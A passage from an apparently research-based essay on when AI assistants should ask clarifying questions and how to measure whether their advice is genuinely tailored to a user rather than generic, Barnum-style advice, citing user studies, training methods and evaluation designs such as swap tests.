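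High stakes favour asking first, especially when the user couldn't easily undo a mistake. If an assistant drafts an email in too formal a tone, the user will see the problem and fix it, so the assistant may as well assume a tone and start writing. For agents that act on a user's behalf, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects a model to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An agent could reasonably choose the font for an invitation without asking, but it should confirm the date with the user before sending it to 200 people.

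Privacy is one reason to give conditional advice instead of asking a question. A user may not want to tell a company's chatbot about her immigration status or a diagnosis, particularly on an employer's account. She can use advice such as "If your right to stay depends on your job, find a new sponsor before you resign" without revealing whether it applies to her. If the assistant needs to ask, it can explain why and offer to cover the possible cases if she would rather not answer.

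Some users can't answer a clarifying question. Asking the woman whether her visa would lapse doesn't help if she has never read its conditions. The assistant could tell her where to look them up and advise her not to resign until she has. When the user can't find out, the assistant should prefer advice that does reasonably well in every case. In the savings example, "Repay debt first" is always worth at least 2, while "Buy an index fund" can be worth −10.

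In the first of the Google health studies by Sayres and colleagues, ten people discussed their own symptoms with two versions of a chatbot. One version answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second version. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

Users may also overlook a question that comes after an answer. Nearly everyone in the first study answered at least one of the chatbot's questions. In the second study, the chatbot gave longer answers and didn't always put its questions in the same place, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some didn't notice the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". An assistant that answers first should therefore keep the answer short and put the question where users will see it.

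For their final study, Sayres and colleagues put the questions and the answer in separate columns. The 130 participants also used an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but on average had no clear preference for which to use next time. The two versions also differed in layout, so the questions may not account for all of the difference in ratings.

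Labelling general advice as general makes the user less likely to mistake it for insight into her life. Developers who train on users' ratings may be reluctant to do this, because people rated a Barnum text lower when they knew it wasn't personal.

### Arguments for asking and for answering anyway

The best reason to ask a clarifying question is that users often don't know which facts matter. A participant in the first Google study said one of her main problems was working out how much information to give. Someone who asks about investing may think of her debts as a separate topic, and a good question shows her the connection. A conditional answer can do this too, and she can return to it when her circumstances change, such as after she pays off her credit card, to see what to do next.

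Asking a clarifying question can be better than giving everyone the same advice, despite the usual objections that questions take time and some people will leave. In the savings example, suppose a quarter of users give up when the assistant asks, and get nothing. The other three quarters get advice worth 10, less 2 for having to answer a question, so asking is worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 on average. The best single answer is worth 4.4, so asking would remain better until 45 percent of users left. But the conditional answer is worth 8.84, so losing some users may justify covering both cases in one reply, though it doesn't justify giving everyone the same advice.

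Correcting a draft can also be easier than answering questions about what you want. Someone who can't describe the tone she wants for a wedding speech can probably tell when a draft is too solemn. This is a good argument for answering first when the user can see what is wrong with the draft. It is much weaker for advice, because a woman who doesn't know that her visa matters can't see that "Take a few months off" is a mistake.

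Another objection is that adults can decide for themselves what to reveal, and that an assistant should answer the question they asked. An assistant oversteps if it demands someone's income, marital status and medical history before it will discuss pensions. But a single optional question leaves the choice with the user, and giving a reason for it tells her how her answer would affect the advice, which she needs to know to choose sensibly.

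A less obvious objection comes from an experiment in which questions made people check the assistant's work less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as choosing a flat, planning a trip or ordering a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and half got a reply immediately. Everyone did three tasks, and in two of them the reply broke one of the requirements. In one task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, then recommend a suitable self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

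| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. People who answered questions got replies that followed their stated preferences, and they asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste. The others got options that matched their preferences only by chance. But a reply can follow someone's preference for installing a lock herself and still recommend one that won't arrive on time. Among the people who answered questions, 60 percent accepted a faulty reply when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it concerned something else. They seem to have considered a topic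 settled once they had discussed it.

This resembles the effect of a cold reader repeating the client's own words, except that the assistant did use what people told it. People wrongly assumed that it had got the rest right too. The participants' choices had no real consequences for them, and people spending their own money might check more carefully. In addition, two thirds of the assistant's replies contained deliberate mistakes. With a more reliable assistant, users would have less reason to check, and checking less would do less harm.

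These results show that a question's value depends on what the user does afterwards as well as on what the assistant learns, but they don't show that assistants should stop asking. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its answer most carefully on the points it has just asked about, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there. It could also tell the user which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions.

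### Training a model to choose

Training on ratings of single replies may discourage a model from asking questions. Several recent methods instead train the model through whole conversations with a simulated user, usually another language model that has been given the missing facts. The methods differ mainly in what they reward.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the model two penalties before each conversation, one for asking a question and one for each word of its final answer. The model can then guess what the user means, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus any penalties incurred. Suppose someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's.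 The model should ask if the penalty for questions is low, give both numbers if the penalty for words is low, and guess if both penalties are high.

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on the conversations that scored highest under each set of penalties. They also gave the penalties to two larger Gemini models without training them. The table shows how often each model asked a question as the penalty for asking rose.

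| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained for this task | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, untrained for this task | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose, when it should have asked less. The trained model correctly asked less often as the penalty rose, and it also behaved sensibly at penalties it hadn't seen in training. On ambiguous questions about company finances, it scored 54.3 after penalties, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly.

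Its decisions about individual questions were less reliable. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 should have changed its decision, it made the right change 45 percent of the time on trivia and 62 percent on finance. A developer would also have to supply the penalties, which vary from user to user. Someone driving may prefer a short exchange to a long answer, while someone at a desk may prefer the long answer.

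Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the decision to ask from the choice of question. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first is a bonus for asking about a request that the training data label as ambiguous, with an equal penalty for failing to ask about such a request or for asking about a clear one. The second, counterfactual information gain, measures how useful the user's reply was. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Before scaling, a reply that doubles the probability gives a reward of about 0.69, and a reply that leaves it unchanged gives zero.

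One of their examples shows why the second reward is needed. A user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax), and the accounts list figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, but the user only repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

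The next table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed each reward. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one.

| Rewards used | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
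| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and the information gain made its questions more useful. But the model still responded to about a quarter of the clear requests with a question. Only about 16 percent of the requests in this benchmark are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its questions went to users who had already said enough. Information gain also differs from the value of a question because it ignores the stakes. The model earns the same reward for doubling the probability of the right answer whether a mistake would waste five minutes of the user's time or make her lose her visa.

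CLEAT, the method from the flight example, tries to measure a question's value directly. Huang and colleagues stop a practice conversation and continue it in two ways with the same simulated user. In one version, the assistant asks a particular question. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, and may still ask a question of its own. The difference between the average outcomes is the question's value for that assistant. A small second model learns to predict this difference, and the assistant asks only when the prediction is above zero. The researchers repeat the measurements throughout training because a question becomes more valuable as the assistant gets better at using replies, and less valuable as it gets better at managing without them.

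With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7 percent on travel planning, compared with 50.5 for the next best method and 43.8 for a method that rewards information gain. Its lead was under one point in two of the other settings. Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions the model practised. On airline and telecom tasks, this worked worse than choosing without such guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the assistant needed for the task.

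All these results come from simulated users, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) also includes tests with real ones. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests for an image. In training, the assistant could question a simulated user, who answered only what it asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description, so the assistant had to ask about what it was most likely to be missing.

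When Qwen3-8B could ask one question for each missing detail, it recovered 28 percent of the details before training and 78 percent afterwards. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

The researchers then asked 76 people to recreate photographs with an image generator, answering as many of the assistant's questions as they liked. People answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained model and 4.90 from the original, and the trained model's questions brought the images closer to the target. People also finished sooner with the trained model, in 440 seconds instead of 534, although its longer questions meant more reading and writing overall. The number of questions is therefore an imperfect measure of the effort they require from the user.

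These participants could look up any answer in the photograph in front of them. Someone who feels stuck at work has nothing similar to check for what she wants, and may change her mind while answering. The training reward also gave every missing detail equal weight, whereas in her case the visa matters more than almost everything else. In the simulations, when the trained models controlled how much they asked, they stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

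### Using the reply

Teaching a model to ask clarifying questions may be easier than teaching it to use the replies. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models on example conversations from the finance benchmark that Li and colleagues used. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B asked in 68 percent of these cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 71 percent. But when they asked, only 28 and 18 percent of their final answers were correct, respectively. Su and Healey conclude that answering well after the reply is a larger bottleneck than deciding whether to ask.

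Poor questions may be part of the problem. If a model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied only that the question was irrelevant, so the model still lacked the fact it needed. Su and Healey acknowledge that a model can correctly decide to ask and then ask the wrong question. Their figures therefore include both failures caused by bad questions and failures to use good replies, and don't show which is more common. In Litvak and Liu's experiment, replies improved Claude's advice only when a form had guided its questions, which also suggests that the questions matter.

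The bottleneck also seems to depend on training. CIGAsk started from a model of the same size and family as Su and Healey's Qwen model, and scored 0.768 on the requests it asked about. That score gives partial credit and includes some clear requests, so it isn't directly comparable with 18 percent. But a gap this large suggests that rewarding a model for useful questions and correct final answers helps more than training it to imitate example conversations.

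Asking questions can make a model's answers worse until it can use the replies well. When Li and colleagues instructed an untrained Qwen model to ask a question every time, its answer score was 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly. In the savings example, suppose that after hearing about the user's debts, the assistant gives the right advice only 60 percent of the time and the opposite advice otherwise. Its advice is then worth 5.36 on average, or 3.36 after subtracting 2 for asking, which is less than the 4.4 it could get without asking. To break even, it would have to use the reply correctly about 69 percent of the time.

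## How to measure specificity and real applicability

Asking users how well advice suited them can't show whether an assistant asked the right questions and used the replies well, because a high rating may mean that the advice suits this user in particular or that it would suit almost anyone. Psychologists studying how well people judge one another had the same problem in the 1950s.

### Knowing people and knowing a person

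In a typical study of the time, a judge met someone and then predicted how that person would fill in a questionnaire. Researchers treated accurate predictions as a sign of empathy or insight. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that a judge could predict well without any insight into the person. (The journal version appeared in 1955.) He measured error as the squared difference between predicted and actual answers, and split it into four parts:

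- **Elevation:** whether the judge uses the same part of the rating scale as people generally do.
- **Differential elevation:** whether the judge knows who tends to give high answers overall.
- **Stereotype accuracy:** whether the judge knows how people in general answer each question.
- **Differential accuracy:** whether the judge knows how this person's answer to each question differs from other people's.

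The last two matter most for advice. Forer's class shows how high stereotype accuracy can be. Of his 39 students, 38 accepted that they were self-critical and 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Someone who knew nothing about any individual student could predict that all of them would accept the first statement and none would accept the second, and would be right 65 times out of 78, or 83 percent of the time.

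Cronbach illustrated the split with data from eight applicants for interviewing jobs, who interviewed one another and predicted each other's answers to eight questions. Their predictions of the average answers correlated with the real averages at about 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Their predictions of how individuals differed were generally only slightly better than chance. Cronbach said that eight people were too few to generalise from, but later research is consistent with his results. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) reports that people generally know less about what is distinctive in someone's personality than about what is typical.

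They also point out that the typical personality profile is flattering, because most people report more good traits than bad. A judge who describes everyone favourably will therefore seem to understand them. This is a reason to distrust a high rating for a warm, complimentary reply.

Researchers now usually separate the two kinds of accuracy by subtracting the average. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, subtracted the sample's average answer to each question from each person's own answer. Suppose people rate themselves 6 out of 7 for kindness and 3 for shyness on average, and one woman gives herself 6 and 5. A description with scores of 6 and 3 matches her kindness exactly, but it also describes the average person. After the subtraction, her scores are 0 and +2 and the description's are 0 and 0, so the description contains nothing distinctive about her.

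### When tailoring adds error

Cronbach's analysis also shows that treating people differently can be worse than treating them alike. Suppose a teacher estimates the IQs of pupils whose real scores have a standard deviation of 16, and that the estimates correlate with the real scores at 0.4. If the teacher gets the class average right, the average squared error is

error = *s*² + 16² − 2 × 0.4 × 16 × *s*

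where *s* is the standard deviation of the teacher's estimates.

| How the teacher estimates | Spread of estimates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every pupil the class average | 0 | 256 |
| Makes cautious distinctions | 6.4 | 215 |
| Spreads estimates as widely as real scores | 16 | 307 |

In all three cases the teacher knows something about the pupils, but does worse by acting on it boldly than by ignoring it. The best spread is the real spread multiplied by the correlation, here 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. Cronbach concluded that a teacher who isn't well informed about individual pupils should probably use a standard method that suits the typical pupil. He also cites evidence that judges predicted a stranger's answers better by describing the typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

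An assistant that has only nine words from the user should usually stay close to the advice that suits most people who send those words, unless it can learn more. A test that rewarded specificity alone would push it towards bold guesses, so researchers also need to measure whether the advice would serve the user.

### The swap test

The swap test applies Cronbach's distinction to advice. Researchers collect the advice written for each of many people with the same question. Each person then rates two pieces of advice, their own and a stranger's, without knowing which is which.

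specificity = average rating of own advice − average rating of a stranger's advice

If people rate advice written for them 4.3 out of 5 and advice written for a stranger 4.1, only the 0.2-point difference reflects how specific the advice is to them. They rated the stranger's advice highly too, perhaps because it was sensible and pleasantly written, or because they rate everything generously. A company that published only the 4.3 could make a generic assistant look highly personal.

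Chance could also produce a difference of 0.2. Suppose the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 across people. With 25 people, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 1/√25 = 0.2, as large as the difference. With 400 people, it is 0.05, so the same difference would be four standard errors, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

The stranger should have asked the same question. If the woman who feels stuck at work received a stranger's advice about insomnia, she would rate it low because it was about the wrong subject. If both people sent the same nine words to an assistant that knew nothing else about them, the true difference would be zero, since the replies could differ only by chance. Researchers can include some pairs like this to check that nothing else in their procedure reveals whose advice is whose.

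An assistant can do well on the swap test by repeating the user's details. "Since you've spent eight years in the same post, talk to your manager" would appeal to the bored worker and sound wrong to the woman with the visa, even if her own reply also told her to talk to her manager. To prevent this, researchers can rewrite each reply in a uniform style, keeping only the recommendations, the reasons and any details that affect what to do. If the gap in ratings falls from 0.8 to 0.2, three quarters of the apparent specificity came from wording and details that didn't affect the advice.

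Good advice can have a gap of zero, because two people with chest pain should both get it checked. People also can't judge advice by facts they don't know about, such as the conditions of a visa, so a large gap doesn't guarantee that the advice is good.

### Choosing your own advice

A stricter version uses no ratings. Each person sees four pieces of advice, one written for them and three written for strangers who asked the same question, and picks the one they think is theirs. Neither generous participants nor an assistant that flatters everyone equally can inflate the result.

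Someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If 31 of 100 people choose correctly, that is 6 more than the 25 we would expect by chance. The standard error is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3, so the result is about 1.4 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce 31 or more correct choices about one time in ten, which is too often to count this as evidence that people recognised their advice. With 100 people, 34 correct choices would be two standard errors above chance, while 31 percent correct among 400 people would be 2.8 above.

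When people try to pick out their own advice from four options, some will choose correctly by guessing. If a share *k* recognise their advice and the rest guess, the share who choose correctly is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. If 31 percent choose correctly, *k* is 0.08, so only about 8 people in 100 recognised their advice and another 23 guessed correctly.

Echoing is even more damaging here than in the swap test. A single mention of a user's job title could raise the score to 100 percent without making the advice more suitable, so researchers have to remove such clues first. They should also ask people separately which piece of advice they would follow, because someone may recognise the advice written for her and still think that advice written for a stranger is better.

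The choice of judges also matters. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to train and prompt a model to imitate the volunteer. Judges then ranked the volunteer's real answers alongside five imitations by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real answers first most often. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile covering education, work and demographic details, ranked one of the imitations significantly higher than the real answers.

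The experiment had only one volunteer, so it can't show how common this is, and imitating someone differs from advising them. But it suggests that people who know someone only from a profile may choose what seems typical of that kind of person over what is true of the individual. Paid raters with a short description of the user are in the same position as those strangers, so they are a poor substitute for the user in this test.

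### Automatic swaps

Researchers can run swap tests without human judges if they have texts to compare the replies with. An early example comes from Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024), in *Reviewer2*, who trained language models to write reviews of scientific papers. They wanted to know whether a review was about the paper or would fit any paper. Their score is

specificity = similarity to human reviews of the same paper − average similarity to human reviews of other papers

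When Gao and colleagues trained a model on papers and reviews in the usual way, its reviews became less specific. After 500 training steps, a sample review credited the paper with "a simple and efficient differentiable data generation pipeline". After 2,000 steps, the model wrote only Barnum statements, saying that a paper was well written and technically sound. The researchers explain that human reviewers comment on different things, so the model learns a safe average of what they say. Specificity instead rose with training when one model chose which aspects of the paper to discuss and a second wrote the review.

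A generic review can still score well by repeating the paper's title and methods, because the human reviews of that paper mention them too. Comparing an assistant's advice with a human expert's advice to the same user would have the same problem, since both would mention her job whether or not they recommended the same thing.

In profile replacement, another automatic swap, researchers keep the request and replace the information about the user. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) used it in *PRIME* on posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. Their model learned from a poster's history and predicted which reply had persuaded that person. It did best with the poster's own history, as we would expect if it used individual information. Surprisingly, it did worst with the histories of similar people and somewhat better with those of dissimilar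 people.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar person's history leads the model to confidently apply the wrong preferences, while an irrelevant history makes it fall back on general knowledge. If so, a drop in performance after swapping profiles may partly measure the harm from the wrong profile rather than the help from the right one. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding a condition with no profile. If a model scores 34 with the right profile, 31 with none and 28 with a stranger's, only 3 of the 6 points between the right and wrong profiles come from personalisation.

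Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, included both comparisons. They gave a model records of what a user had done before, such as headlines the user had written, and measured how much these records raised the probability the model assigned to what the user actually wrote next. A user's old headlines might help simply because they show the model what a headline looks like. So Liu and colleagues replaced them with other users' records that matched on the task, topic, relevance and length. For each record, they calculated

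specific gain = gain from the user's record − average gain from matched strangers' records

and counted any negative gain as zero. The table shows what happened across six tasks when they replaced records in different ways. The gain is the average increase in the logarithm of the probability per token, compared with no records, and the quality score is set to 100 for the user's own records.

| Records given to the model | Gain | Quality |
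|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 99.1 |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 98.0 |

Records from matched strangers produced 59 percent of the gain, so only about 41 percent was specific to the user. Using random strangers instead would have raised the apparent specific share to 71 percent, because relevance to the topic would have counted as knowledge of the person. Quality hardly changed in any condition, so a developer who looked only at quality might not notice that the model had the wrong person's records. Liu and colleagues found matches for 87.5 percent of the records. The unmatched records may have included the most unusual ones, in which case the true specific share would be somewhat higher.

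These tests measure how well a model predicts what someone will write or find persuasive, which can differ from what would help them. If the woman with the visa has resigned impulsively from three earlier jobs, a model could use that history to predict that she will resign again, but recommending that she resign would be a mistake. To test advice, researchers could have the assistant choose from a fixed list of options and count how often its choice changes when they replace the user's profile. An assistant that mentions personal details but always makes the same choice would score zero. This count doesn't show whether the changes improve the advice.

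### Asking a model whether advice is tailored

A cheaper method is to show another language model the user's profile and the reply, and ask whether the reply is tailored. Developers can do this thousands of times a day. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference and found that 17 used such judges, while only two ran studies with real users of the system.

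Balepur and colleagues tested whether the judges were reliable. They built a research assistant that reads papers a scientist has chosen, writes a profile of the scientist, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. A model judge given an invented user's profile preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones 91 to 95 percent of the time. In a pilot study, five real users liked both kinds about equally. The pilot was small and used an early version of the assistant, but the contrast suggests that a judge may favour suggestions that match the profile even when users don't value the match.

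In the main study, 21 computer scientists each spent 90 minutes with the assistant and explained what they liked and disliked. They were satisfied with 73 percent of what they judged, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed. In one, the profile presented a habit of the whole field as a trait of the scientist, such as "You enumerate contributions". This fault is close to a Barnum statement and accounted for 12.8 percent of the profile statements that users disliked. The automatic measures missed it even though they included a judge's rating of how specific each profile statement was.

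Balepur and colleagues then told four model judges about the faults and asked them to predict users' satisfaction. The judges saw the same material as the users, a definition of each fault, and six examples. Each disliked item came with two liked ones, so a judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None did significantly better.

This is strong evidence against using these judges as substitutes for users of this assistant, though other prompts, or a judge trained on many users' ratings, might work better. Satisfaction isn't the same as specificity, so a judge that fails to predict what users like could still detect advice that would suit anyone. A developer would need to demonstrate this, for example by giving the judge an undecorated reply and the profiles of two people with the same question, and testing whether it picks the intended recipient more than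 half the time, the rate expected from guessing.

Judges can also change their verdicts when someone rewords the question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on various judging tasks, using the original instructions and four paraphrases of each. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across all tasks, repeating the same wording gave a kappa of 0.89, and human annotators who received different wordings reached 0.80. When the models judged whether a reply in a conversation was "specific", agreement across wordings averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 to 0.55 for GPT-4o.

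Kappa can make the problem look worse than it is when nearly all the verdicts are the same, because even a few disagreements then lower it a lot. In the yes-or-no tasks, which included this one, the original wording agreed with the majority of the five wordings 94.7 percent of the time. "Specific" here also describes a reply within a conversation, without comparing different users. Still, if a judge scores one assistant a few points higher than another for tailoring, the developer should check that the result holds when the wording changes.

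Subasic and colleagues recommend putting the question to the judge in several wordings and keeping only the verdicts it reaches with more than half of them. On three sets of replies, this matched human ratings better than averaging the scores did. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult cases on which the verdict changed with the wording. Combining wordings also can't correct an error that the judge makes with all of them, such as mistaking a repeated job title for tailored advice.

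### Checking against decision-changing facts

All the methods so far measure whether advice differs from person to person. To find out whether it differs in the right ways, researchers need cases where they know which facts should change the answer. They can write pairs of user profiles that differ in one such fact, give the assistant each profile with the same prompt, and check whether it recommends the right option to each user.

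In the earlier example, resigning is worth +3 to the bored worker and −8 to the woman with the visa, while looking for a job first is worth +2 to each. The table shows the average value of each assistant's advice when both people follow the advice they were given and when they follow each other's.

| Assistant | Own advice | Swapped advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to resign and her to look first | 2.5 | −3.0 | +5.5 |
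| Tells both to look first | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Tells him to look first and her to resign | −3.0 | 2.5 | −5.5 |

The difference is a swap test based on the value of the advice instead of ratings. It shows how much the assistant's distinctions between people change the value of its advice, and whether they raise or lower it. In the first column, which shows how well each assistant serves people, the generic assistant is only half a point worse than the ideal one, although its advice isn't specific at all.

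The test also needs pairs that differ in a fact that shouldn't matter, such as commute length. Otherwise, an assistant that changed its advice in response to every detail would do well. An assistant that responds correctly to 80 percent of the decision-changing facts but also changes its recommendation for 30 percent of the irrelevant ones is partly reacting to noise.

An assistant can pass a careless version of this test by listing considerations. "Think about your visa, your savings and your health before you resign" mentions the relevant fact, but the assistant could say it to anyone. Researchers should therefore score what the assistant tells the user to do. They should also place the fact among other details in some cases, and omit it in others to see whether the assistant asks for it.

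The main weakness is that someone has to decide which facts matter. Rating an answer's safety using the user's full profile has the same problem, since the profile may omit an important fact, such as immigration status. Researchers can have several experts judge each pair independently and keep only the pairs on which they agree. This favours facts whose importance an expert can judge with confidence, as an employment lawyer can with a visa, over personal ones, such as how much someone would regret leaving her friends at work, which no expert can judge.

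### What happens after people act

The most direct test of applicability is whether people end up better off. Researchers randomly assign people to receive tailored or generic advice, wait for the consequences, and compare outcomes chosen in advance. For career advice, these might include income, hours, and whether the person still has a job and the right to live in the country. Asking people whether the advice helped would bring back the problem with ratings.

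The comparison should include everyone in each group, because people who follow advice may be more motivated than those who don't. Including everyone reduces the measured effect. If tailoring helps only those who follow the advice, and 75 percent do, a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations among them becomes an average of 0.15 across the whole group.

Averages can also hide a large benefit to a small group. Suppose 5 percent of people who feel stuck at work have a visa that depends on their job, and that tailored advice is worth 10 points more than generic advice to them but nothing extra to everyone else. The average benefit is then half a point, which a trial could easily miss. Before the trial starts, researchers should name the facts they will examine that could change a person's decision, and recruit enough people to whom those facts apply.

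An assistant can do well on a badly chosen outcome by giving timid advice. If success means completing the plan, "Update your CV this week" will score higher than "Find a new sponsor". A short trial, like the British one, also favours advice with quick results. Even a good trial tests only one version of an assistant, which the company may have replaced by the time the results arrive.

### A trial that separates tailoring from the label

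None of these measures alone can show how much of an assistant's appeal comes from the Barnum effect. That requires an experiment that varies both the advice and what people believe about it, which the studies so far have not included.

Participants would type a question about a real problem in their own words and then fill in a detailed questionnaire about their circumstances. Half would receive advice based on their own questionnaire, and the other half would receive advice written for another participant who had asked much the same question but whose circumstances called for a different answer. Within each group, the researchers would tell a random half that the advice was written for them and the rest that it was general advice for anyone with their question. One model would write all the advice, at similar length and without repeating personal details, so that participants couldn't easily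 tell when this description was false.

Participants would then rate how well the advice suited them. The table gives invented averages out of 5 for six possible patterns.

| What matters | Tailored, told personal | Tailored, told general | Untailored, told personal | Untailored, told general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Only the tailoring | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
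| Both, independently | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| The label, if the fit is poor | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| The label makes people stricter | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Neither | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The Barnum effect would explain much of what people call good advice if only the label mattered, but little if only the tailoring did. In the third pattern, tailoring adds 0.5 and the label adds 0.4, so a company could gain almost as much by claiming to personalise its advice as by actually personalising it.

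The fourth pattern would be more worrying, because the label would make up for a poor fit and people would be most easily misled when the advice was wrong for them. In the fifth, falsely calling advice personal would backfire, because the label would lead people to check the advice against their lives and mark it down if it didn't fit. If neither the label nor the fit mattered, people might be judging the advice by its warmth or general good sense. They might also have missed important differences in the advice, which is why the trial needs a second measure.

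To measure real applicability, a panel of experts would read each participant's full questionnaire and score how well the advice would serve that person. The experts wouldn't know what the participant had been told about the advice, so the label couldn't affect their scores. If users' ratings followed the label while the panel's scores followed the tailoring, users would be judging the advice by what they were told about it, not by how well it fit them. If the panel saw no benefit from tailoring either, the researchers would have chosen facts that rarely changed the right answer, and it would be reasonable for users to rate tailored and generic advice the same.

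The last two patterns with a label effect are the hardest to detect, because researchers have to compare the label's effect on tailored advice with its effect on untailored advice. With 1,000 people split equally among the four groups and ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.06 for the overall effect of tailoring or of the label, and 0.13 for the difference between the label's two effects. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall effects would take 4,000 people.

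The researchers would also have to protect participants from harmful advice, since half would receive advice written for someone else. The panel could remove dangerous mismatches before anyone read them, although this would understate the value of tailoring. Participants should learn whether the advice was written for them before they act on it. A follow-up trial of how people act on advice would therefore need a different comparison, such as tailored advice against safe general advice, with both labelled accurately.

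The follow-up matters because a label can change how many people follow the same advice. Suppose calling advice personal raises the share who follow it from 60 to 75 percent. If the advice is worth +2 to the recipient, the average benefit rises from 1.2 to 1.5. For advice to resign, worth −8 to the woman with the visa, the average harm rises from 4.8 to 6.
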